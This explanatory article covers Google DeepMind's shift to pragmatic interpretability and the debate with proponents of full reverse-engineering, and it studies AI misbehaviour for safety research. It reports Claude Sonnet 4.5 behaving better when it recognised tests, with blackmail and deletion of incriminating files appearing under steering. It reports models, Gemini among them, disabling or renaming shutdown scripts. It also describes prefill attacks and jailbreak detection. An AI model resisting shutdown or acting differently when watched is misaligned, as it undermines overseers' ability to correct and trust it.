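# Choosing interpretability tools by the research goal: Neel Nanda's method-agnostic approach and its critics

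## What interpretability researchers hoped for, and why one team changed course

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals: the weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produces, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. The internals need explaining because nobody designs a modern AI system part by part. Developers feed enormous amounts of data to a flexible algorithm and adjust it trillions of times to improve its answers, but this process doesn't show them why the resulting system works.

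Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers him a founder of a field that grew in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. During 2025, Nanda and his team stopped trying to fully understand neural networks and turned to narrower safety problems, using whatever method worked.

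### The inside of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text through a stack of perhaps a hundred layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

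A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, fit a formula that separates the two groups, and apply it to new texts. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a project led by Andy Arditi, which found that a single direction represents a model's refusal of a request.

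A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one behaviour. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from its models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the representation of Dallas triggers one of Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. Researchers can use activation patching to check a claim about where a model stores a fact. They ask the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, ask the same about Babe Ruth, and copy the activations of one part of the network from the first run into the second. If the answer switches to basketball, that part carries the fact.

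These are white-box methods, because they read or change a model's internals. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

Completely reverse-engineering a network would mean naming every concept it represents and tracing every circuit that connects them, until all its behaviour was explained. Nanda had reason to think this might be possible. Early in his career, he studied a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. He worked out from its weights that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, a method nobody had taught it. He thought researchers might be able to continue this way until they understood everything important in a large model.

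Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where it is open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. He thinks watching a model's behaviour is not enough to detect deceit, because it is like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal that it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive first.

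### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of this optimism rested on a technique for listing a model's concepts. Researchers had first hoped that each neuron, one number in the list of activations, would represent one concept. A few did, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts' directions overlap.

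*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) models the activations y as y ≈ Wz, where z lists the strength of every concept and each column of the matrix W is one concept's direction. Since z is longer than y, infinitely many values of z fit any given y. Choosing among them requires a further assumption. The usual one is sparsity, which means that a model may represent millions of concepts, but only a few are relevant to any particular word.

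A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that builds on this assumption. It works as follows.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations y at one layer.
2. An encoder multiplies y by a matrix and sets weak or negative results to zero. This gives a new list h, usually much longer than y, in which almost every entry is zero. The entries are called latents.
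3. A decoder tries to rebuild y from h. It takes the direction belonging to each active latent, scales it by the latent's strength and adds the results to get Wh.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, weighted by λ. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once and explain nothing. Some versions, including Google DeepMind's, penalise the number of active latents instead of their total size.

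Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts an SAE will learn. After training, a person or another AI model reads the passages that activate a latent and guesses what the latent represents. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million such features in one mid-sized model, including one for musical genres that express discontent.

If a few meaningful latents could rebuild each activation exactly, researchers would have a complete inventory of what the model represents at that layer. Lower error looked like progress because it meant the inventory left less out. The error was also easy to compute and compare. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on SAEs.

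The team later regretted using this measure. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that announced its new approach, points out that nobody knew how to interpret a lower but nonzero error, or how low the error had to be for any given purpose. Sparsity is also only a stand-in for meaning. Nanda's example is a model that represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". Both are active on the word "elephant", but an SAE can activate one fewer latent by folding the first into the second. Its other latent then represents "starts with E, except for elephant", which is sparser but doesn't match any concept people have.

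### The March 2025 test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the team that included Nanda, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had no list of a model's true concepts to check SAEs against, so they asked whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if the technique would one day help with hard safety problems, it should already help with a task defined without reference to interpretability.

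The researchers chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied, so a successful jailbreak still counted as harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them innocent, such as a request to count the words in the text.

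The main test used unfamiliar data. It had 3,850 prompts, mostly from other datasets, and included two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that were not in the 4,046 training examples. The team expected SAEs to do better here, because an ordinary probe uses all the activations and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE latents should be less likely to do so.

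The ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. It ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

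Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the SAE had thrown relevant information away.

| | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the linear probe on real activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop in performance on the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
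| Drop in performance on the chat-trained SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was more than 25 times as large on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. An SAE that looks nearly lossless on ordinary text can therefore lack what a monitor needs to detect a new jailbreak.

Smith and colleagues could not say why SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAEs may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or accidental patterns may have their own latents, so that a sparse probe can rely on them as easily as on the real signal. Only the first explanation would count against the method itself, and the team guessed that several applied.

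One classification task on one model is weak evidence about a whole technique, and the team said it would not have changed direction on this result alone. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, compared SAE probes with simpler methods on many datasets. The SAE probes did better on some, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may not predict performance well on the tasks people care about.

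The resources SAEs required were also a factor. Nanda estimated that the SAEs his team released for Gemma 2 took about as much computing power as training GPT-3, and about 20 petabytes of storage. The team gave basic SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

### Where SAEs still help

SAEs did help the March project find a flaw in its data. When the researchers looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the ordinary probes that went on to outperform the SAE-based probes. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also uncover such flaws.

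Both the team and Nanda distinguish searching for something known from searching for something unknown. When researchers have examples of what they are looking for, a probe takes fewer resources than an SAE and usually works better. SAEs can suggest ideas when nobody knows what to look for. Google DeepMind credits them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping researchers extract a hidden goal from a model.

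Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) does not fit that division. It describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Privacy ruled out training on customers' real data, so the probes were trained on synthetic messages and then applied to real ones. SAE probes lost much less accuracy than ordinary probes when moved from synthetic to real messages, and Rakuten put them into use. Goodfire sells interpretability and has an interest in the result, but it also reports that a smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another.

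Google DeepMind concedes the point in a footnote, but replies that the SAE probe did worse on English-only data. This is limited support, because Goodfire compared languages using synthetic data similar to the training set, which doesn't show which probe would work better on real English messages. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies: a larger shift between training and use, a smaller SAE, text in Japanese, and a task that classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts.

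Barin-Pacela and colleagues revise the diagnosis. They built artificial data with known concepts and trained SAEs on some combinations of those concepts, but the SAEs failed on new combinations. To test whether the encoder was at fault, the researchers replaced its single quick pass with a slower procedure that solves the problem afresh for each input. This did not fix the failure. When they supplied the true concept directions, the slower procedure recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The SAEs had learned the wrong directions, which a better encoder could not correct.

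They argue that linear probes are vulnerable too. Suppose a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. A typical model has 4,096 activations, which is enough for a nonlinear method to recover the active concepts in principle (it needs about 920) but too few for a linear one (about 20,000). A linear probe that is perfect on its training data can then fail on new combinations of concepts, although probes did not fail on harmful intent. The older methods that learn better directions, a possible remedy, also broke down as the number of concepts grew. On real activations, the approach beat ordinary probes only on Pythia-70M, a very small model, while on the larger Gemma 2 2B the reported gain was over SAEs. SAEs may be repairable, but nobody has yet shown a repair that works at the size of a frontier model.

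### From a guarantee to a contribution

In May 2025 Nanda published a post, in a personal capacity, arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He had once accepted the argument that a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would struggle to fake its internal processing, so only interpretability can reveal whether to trust it. He still agreed that behaviour is weak evidence, but argued that evidence from internals has equally serious faults. The tools miss concepts, and researchers have no ground truth to check their findings against. Failing to find deception does not show that there is none, and even someone who understood 99% of a model would still have to worry about the remaining 1%.

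Nanda did not think that any other method could offer a guarantee either. About two months later, he told 80,000 Hours that this would be like guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. He recommended a portfolio of imperfect checks that fail in different ways. Amodei's scan is closer to this than the two titles suggest, since he promised only a high probability of finding problems and wanted to use the scan alongside other techniques. He and Nanda disagree about how good the scan can become. Nanda limited his forecast to research by humans, because he did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve.

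In the interview he said he had moved from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". He did not call for less investment. Partial understanding had already produced things he valued, especially probes, which need so little compute that they can run on every request a model receives.

### What stands in the way of full understanding

One obstacle the team lists is approximation error, which shows no sign of going away. When researchers make SAEs larger, the new latents pick up concepts from the part of the activations that smaller SAEs failed to reconstruct, so this error isn't just noise from overlapping concepts. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, while Anthropic had found 30 million. Superposition can also spread a concept across several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer captures only part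 of it.

The team suspects that the error arises because only part of a model's structure is clear. That part drives the main features of the model's behaviour, and the rest is a long tail of small, messy rules of thumb. Even a simple answer, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, may combine a stored fact with a learned association between "Jordan" and the sport and a general bias towards basketball as a common answer. Interpretability researchers have made progress on the clear part but little on the tail. Some try to avoid the problem by building models that are easier to interpret, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for frontier models.

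Self-repair makes it harder to learn what a component of a language model does. The natural test is to disable the component and see what changes. But other components often compensate for the loss, so the output may barely change even if the disabled component was important.

Another obstacle is that models now reason at length. A circuit usually describes one pass through the layers, which produces one token, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. It draws each token partly at random and then reads it back as input, so a calculation can take far more steps than the layers of a single pass allow. Many standard techniques trace how a small change in one number affects the result, and this tracing fails at every random draw. An agent that also searches the web or runs code does part of its work in other programs, which have no activations to read.

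## The pragmatic position: start from a goal and use the simplest tool that works

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published two posts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains how the team thinks researchers should choose and test their projects. *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* lists the problems the team considers worth working on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The team kept the posts separate because it thought readers might accept the method but prefer other problems.

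### What the team wants interpretability to do

A theory of change is an account of how research would lead to the outcome the researcher cares about. The team no longer expected to be able to use interpretability to certify that a model was not deceiving anyone, so it looked for theories of change that didn't depend on highly confident explanations. It thinks interpretability is good for finding the main factors behind a behaviour, including unexpected ones, but bad for producing complete or precise explanations.

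One example is what the team calls the science of misalignment. Suppose a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code. If it was carrying out a hidden plan, its developer should sound the alarm and look for a thorough fix, but if it was confused, a smaller fix is enough. Investigators only have to explain this one incident, which is much easier than proving that the model will never misbehave. The team admits that this doesn't solve the harder problem of what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving its developers.

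The team also wants to help other areas of AI safety where the usual methods fail. For example, developers test models for bad behaviour, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A steering vector might suppress that recognition. Researchers could also compare a model before and after safety training to see what the training changed. Where developers want useful work from a model they don't trust, they could use probes to check everything it does and slower methods to investigate whatever the probes flag.

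### From a goal to a test

A focused project starts with a theory of change and narrows it to a specific goal. Someone who wants to catch AIs that scheme against their developers might decide to work on identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. The team calls an intermediate goal like this a North Star. Since nobody can study future systems yet, the researcher also needs a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. Sam Marks and colleagues provided one for hidden goals. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on selected examples) to give it a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

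The Google DeepMind team suggests asking whether success on a proxy task would make the researcher more confident of progress towards the North Star. If not, the researcher needs another task. The team thinks reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because it sees no clear North Star that the error tracks.

The researcher then tries every method that might work, starting with those that are simplest and take the least work. The team calls this "method minimalism". The first methods to try include changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, and using probes, steering vectors or prefill attacks. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team found that this crude technique was the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge.

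Researchers should follow this order even if they chose the problem because they expected only a sophisticated white-box method to solve it, since they may be wrong. They should develop a new method only after the standard ones have fallen short and they have investigated why. What counts as simple depends on the circumstances, so a team that already has working software for tracing circuits should use it routinely.

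A new method also has to beat the obvious alternatives. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning when a misleading cue can't be removed from the data. As a proxy task, they tried to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions that represented the unwanted concept from the activations during training. The usual alternative is to get better data, which the team considers an extremely strong baseline. The task didn't allow changes to the data, so their success supports the method only when better data are unavailable.

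Baselines matter less when a project offers an explanation instead of a method. The proxy task can then be a prediction that might be false. For instance, Arditi's finding that a single direction mediates refusal implies that removing this direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. The team wants predictions about behaviour rather than interpretability concepts. It would be more impressed by evidence that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model blackmails someone than by evidence that an SAE latent appears to represent testing.

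Researchers must also keep checking that the proxy still tracks the goal, because a measure can stop being informative once people optimise for it. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The hidden-goal exercise has a similar weakness, because the dataset given to researchers included some of the suspicious documents used in the fine-tuning. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to a clever text search. The team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal, but still thinks the exercise taught researchers something. When every available proxy is poor, the team usually recommends waiting for more capable models.

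### Rules for exploratory work

In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end. The team advises starting in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways and could matter under several theories of change. Examples include long chains of thought and real cases of deception by deployed models. The team leaves out toy models, very small language models and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property. All three are artificial enough that a researcher could spend months on a quirk found nowhere else. The team still supports projects that use them if the project has a convincing North Star and proxy task.

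The researcher sets a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and allows longer when experiments are slow. Every few days, the researcher should step back and ask what the main idea is. When time runs out, they look for a task that validates the insight, and they may design the task around what they found. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, with another fixed limit. Otherwise, they should try another approach to the problem or move on.

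In their project on reasoning models, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with a base model, which had not been trained to reason, and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well by itself. They guessed that the base model already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

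### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is a project by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model also showed a lot of evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised when it was being tested. When Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

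The main test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers made four vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They recorded the model's activations on the last token of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other. They took another ten vectors from an SAE, choosing latents that seemed related to fiction, fakery or testing. They then suppressed each vector in turn while the model responded, and repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios.

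| Test | Responses that mentioned being tested, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% is therefore the highest result from 14 vectors on the most responsive of three tests. On the invented scenarios, most of the vectors produced misaligned actions 1% to 5% of the time, or not at all. Google DeepMind wrote that Anthropic's tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic drew the more moderate conclusion that awareness explained part of the good behaviour, but that the model had also improved. Even with the most effective vector, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the invented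 scenarios.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that a vector meant to represent testing also contained something like ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would then make the model behave worse, even if the model would never have misbehaved in a real situation. Anthropic tried ten random SAE vectors of the same size as the chosen ones, and none caused misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that the chosen vectors contained only evaluation awareness. The prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct, which makes a mixture less likely, but Anthropic said it could not definitively rule one out.

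Evidence from unsteered responses avoids this problem but is weak. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned testing. In the rest, activity in four of the SAE latents predicted good behavior slightly better than chance. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for misaligned responses to such scenarios. Google DeepMind thinks the mixture explanation is probably wrong here, but says anyone who suppresses evaluation awareness should check for it.

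In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the two posts, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that useful work doesn't require deep understanding. Nanda said that years of ambitious reverse-engineering had not helped, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had. This is a little unfair to SAEs. Anthropic had used one to study what changed during training, and found that latents for fake and fictional content had become more active on the tests. In a separate set of longer simulated conversations, one of those latents was among the vectors that most increased bad behaviour, as was a vector from a prompt pair. SAEs helped the researchers work out what to look for, which is the use Nanda's team sees for them, but they did not clearly improve on prompt pairs for steering, and the prompt-pair method takes only minutes.

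Google DeepMind could not think of a method it expected to beat steering for this purpose, but a simpler method did in one later experiment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker more often when its instructions present the scenario as an evaluation. Adding a line that said the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the rate to nearly zero on every dataset, and steering vectors worked less well. Researchers built this model to behave this way, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model that has reason to doubt such a line. The problem has also grown, as Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

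### Lindsey's looser approach

Lindsey's result began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and they found that it blackmailed people more often. They were not following the team's procedure for focused projects. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's group of five starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

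The Sonnet project shows why. If the researchers had optimised for a higher misalignment rate, they could easily have found a vector that simply made the model behave badly, which would have made the final measurement meaningless. They could safely optimise for suppressing evaluation awareness, but that wasn't enough to identify the right vector, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The researchers had to keep exploring.

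A project led by Christina Lu, whom Lindsey supervised, took even longer to find a task. The researchers began by asking what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. After a month or two without a definite goal, they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask whether keeping the activations high along this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task at the start. It thinks Lindsey's group can work with fewer rules because it has excellent judgement and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot to discover. It doesn't expect most readers to have these advantages.

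### Why Gemini seemed to resist being shut down

The team's other main example needed no access to the model's internals. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, reported in *Help keep AI under human control* that some frontier models disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, even when explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind wanted to know whether this behaviour came from a drive to survive or had a more ordinary cause.

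Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a modified version of Palisade's experiment using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through maths problems on a simulated computer, running a command to get each new one, and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third problem, the model saw a warning that running the command again would shut down the computer. If it continued as instructed, it could not submit its answers.

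The researchers read the chain of thought from runs where they had told the model in advance to allow a shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish the maths task or save its progress. This suggested that the model was unsure which instruction took priority. If so, it should comply once the researchers clarified the priority or removed the conflict. They tested both predictions with 1,000 runs of each version.

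| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure, even looking at the files first, so 16% is not the rate of sabotage. But in some of those runs the model did try to disable or rename the shutdown script. The clarified instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The team concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of self-preservation, though they could not rule out a mild preference for it. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility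 that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so the model may not have treated the threat as real.

Palisade also tried clarifying the instructions, but this did not eliminate the resistance. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than its own. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's clarification. The team speculates that these models tend to look for coding puzzles and that a shutdown script resembles one, but it could not check this because the models are closed.

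The experiment explains Gemini's behaviour but leaves open whether that behaviour is dangerous. Palisade wanted to test whether models would resist shutdown to keep pursuing their goals, and Gemini's written reasoning fits that description. A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that an AI that removes obstacles to its task already shows the pattern that worries safety researchers, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Nanda replied that a model trying to finish its current task is different from one that has learned to preserve itself in general, and that this experiment gives no evidence of the general tendency. The team does consider unclear instructions to autonomous agents a real source of accidents.

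### From "and" to "or"

Neither example is mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. The team explains this by distinguishing whether a method uses a model's internals from whether its purpose is to understand the model.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability | Work with model internals, such as steering and monitoring with probes |
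| Black-box methods | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The Sonnet project used internals mainly to control the model, so it belongs in the top right cell. The shutdown study sought an explanation without using internals, so it belongs in the bottom left. The team used to limit itself to work that was both mechanistic and aimed at interpretability, but it now includes work that meets either criterion, which covers every cell except standard machine learning.

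Part of the reason is that the team, like Nanda in his May post, no longer considers white-box methods inherently more rigorous. It thinks that rigour comes from considering several hypotheses and trying to disprove each one, and that interpretability researchers are unusually well practised at this. Choosing which words to change in a prompt to test one explanation against another is much like designing an activation patching experiment. The team therefore recommends choosing problems that suit these skills and using whatever methods work.

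### What the argument depends on

The team mainly wants to make sure that AGI goes well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, because work done now could make the most difference in that case. If AGI does come soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI would have less reason to study current models closely, although the team points out that the same reasoning would apply to almost all experimental safety research.

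The case for regular feedback from objective tasks depends less on these beliefs. The team would recommend it even if AGI were 20 years away, or if the goal were only to understand neural networks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position without making safety the only goal. It argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. It considers how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. For example, an engineer might use the findings to repair a model, or a doctor might use them to decide when to overrule one.

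Orgad and colleagues also criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They think a new way of steering a model should be compared with a well-written prompt or ordinary fine-tuning, and they cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better. They blame the field's incentives, because journals and conferences accept papers on new methods with no demonstrated use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Like Google DeepMind, they still want some researchers to do exploratory work with no immediate application.

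The Google DeepMind team considers reverse-engineering neural networks one bet among several. It can't rule out that this would succeed with more time and investment, and it isn't asking the field to stop. But it thinks the next researcher deciding what to work on would usually do more good with a pragmatic project. That depends on what everyone else is doing, and the team finds it hard to tell how many people are really pursuing full reverse-engineering. Its impression is that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science, and its own members disagree about how much of that there should be. The team does ask ambitious researchers to accept the same standard as everyone else, by showing that their methods help with a task.

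## The case for full understanding and for open-ended curiosity

Within a week of Google DeepMind's two posts, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao was giving a personal opinion and conceded that the goal might be impossible, but thought that researchers should attempt ambitious projects that might fail and that few successes would be more valuable than this one.

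### The debugger argument

Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, which display a few values each time the program runs. The programmer has to piece together what is going wrong from many such outputs. A debugger lets the programmer look directly at the program's internal state and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when behaviour alone can't easily distinguish between the possible explanations, for instance when a model might be scheming.

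A patiently scheming model and an honest one might respond identically to every prompt. Google DeepMind's shutdown study didn't face this difficulty, because its two explanations for the model's behavior predicted different responses to a clearer prompt.

Gao also argues that safety researchers need knowledge that carries over to AGI, which will probably look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety technique works can judge which changes to the model would break the technique. Without that knowledge, the developer is like someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it runs, with no idea when it will fail again. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that the people using them are hoping they last long enough.

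One reader replied that the goal has no workable definition. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Even with unlimited time for each question, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. A more modest goal is an answer that is well supported but unproven. Even that is hard to reach because of self-repair and "negative heads" (components that push against the answer the model eventually gives). The reader also questioned why anyone would still call this goal ambitious.

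The same reader liked most of the research Gao described, thought much of it more likely to apply to very different future systems, and suspected that he and Gao agreed on what to do. The reader objected to choosing a probably impossible goal on the grounds that reaching it would be wonderful.

### Measures on which every method scores zero

Google DeepMind abandoned reconstruction error partly because nobody knew what a given score meant. Gao says ambitious researchers have better measures, and describes two.

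The first one tests explanations of features, the concepts researchers find in a model. Suppose someone claims a feature is active on text that follows an opening quotation mark. Researchers use only this description to predict how active the feature will be on each token. They then run the model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. If the description is accurate and complete, the model should perform as well as before.

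The second tests circuits. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check that the model can still do the task, then disable only the circuit and check that it can't. A stricter version, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference.

Gao admits that the strongest versions of such measures score every existing technique at "precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker versions and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao sees the zeros as a sign of plenty of room for progress, and points out that AI capabilities improved rapidly although nobody had a precise definition of AGI. But a test that every method fails can't show which method is better. Stricter standards also create a bad incentive, because a paper that meets them may report a circuit that looks no more impressive than older ones.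 Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

These measures are better than reconstruction error in one respect, because a perfect score on the first would mean that human-readable descriptions are enough to run the model. But neither meets Google DeepMind's demand for a task outside interpretability, since a researcher could improve either score without getting better at catching a deceptive model.

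### Training a model that people can read

Gao's optimism is based largely on an experiment at OpenAI. In an ordinary dense language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number kept until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to mix unrelated concepts.

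The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that could still do it. They froze every other component at its average activation over the training data, so it carried no information about the input. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

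The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and nine connections. It works in two steps.

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

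Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation predicts that in a very long list, the other tokens should dilute the average and cause the model to write one bracket where it needs two. The researchers confirmed this in the full model and found the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

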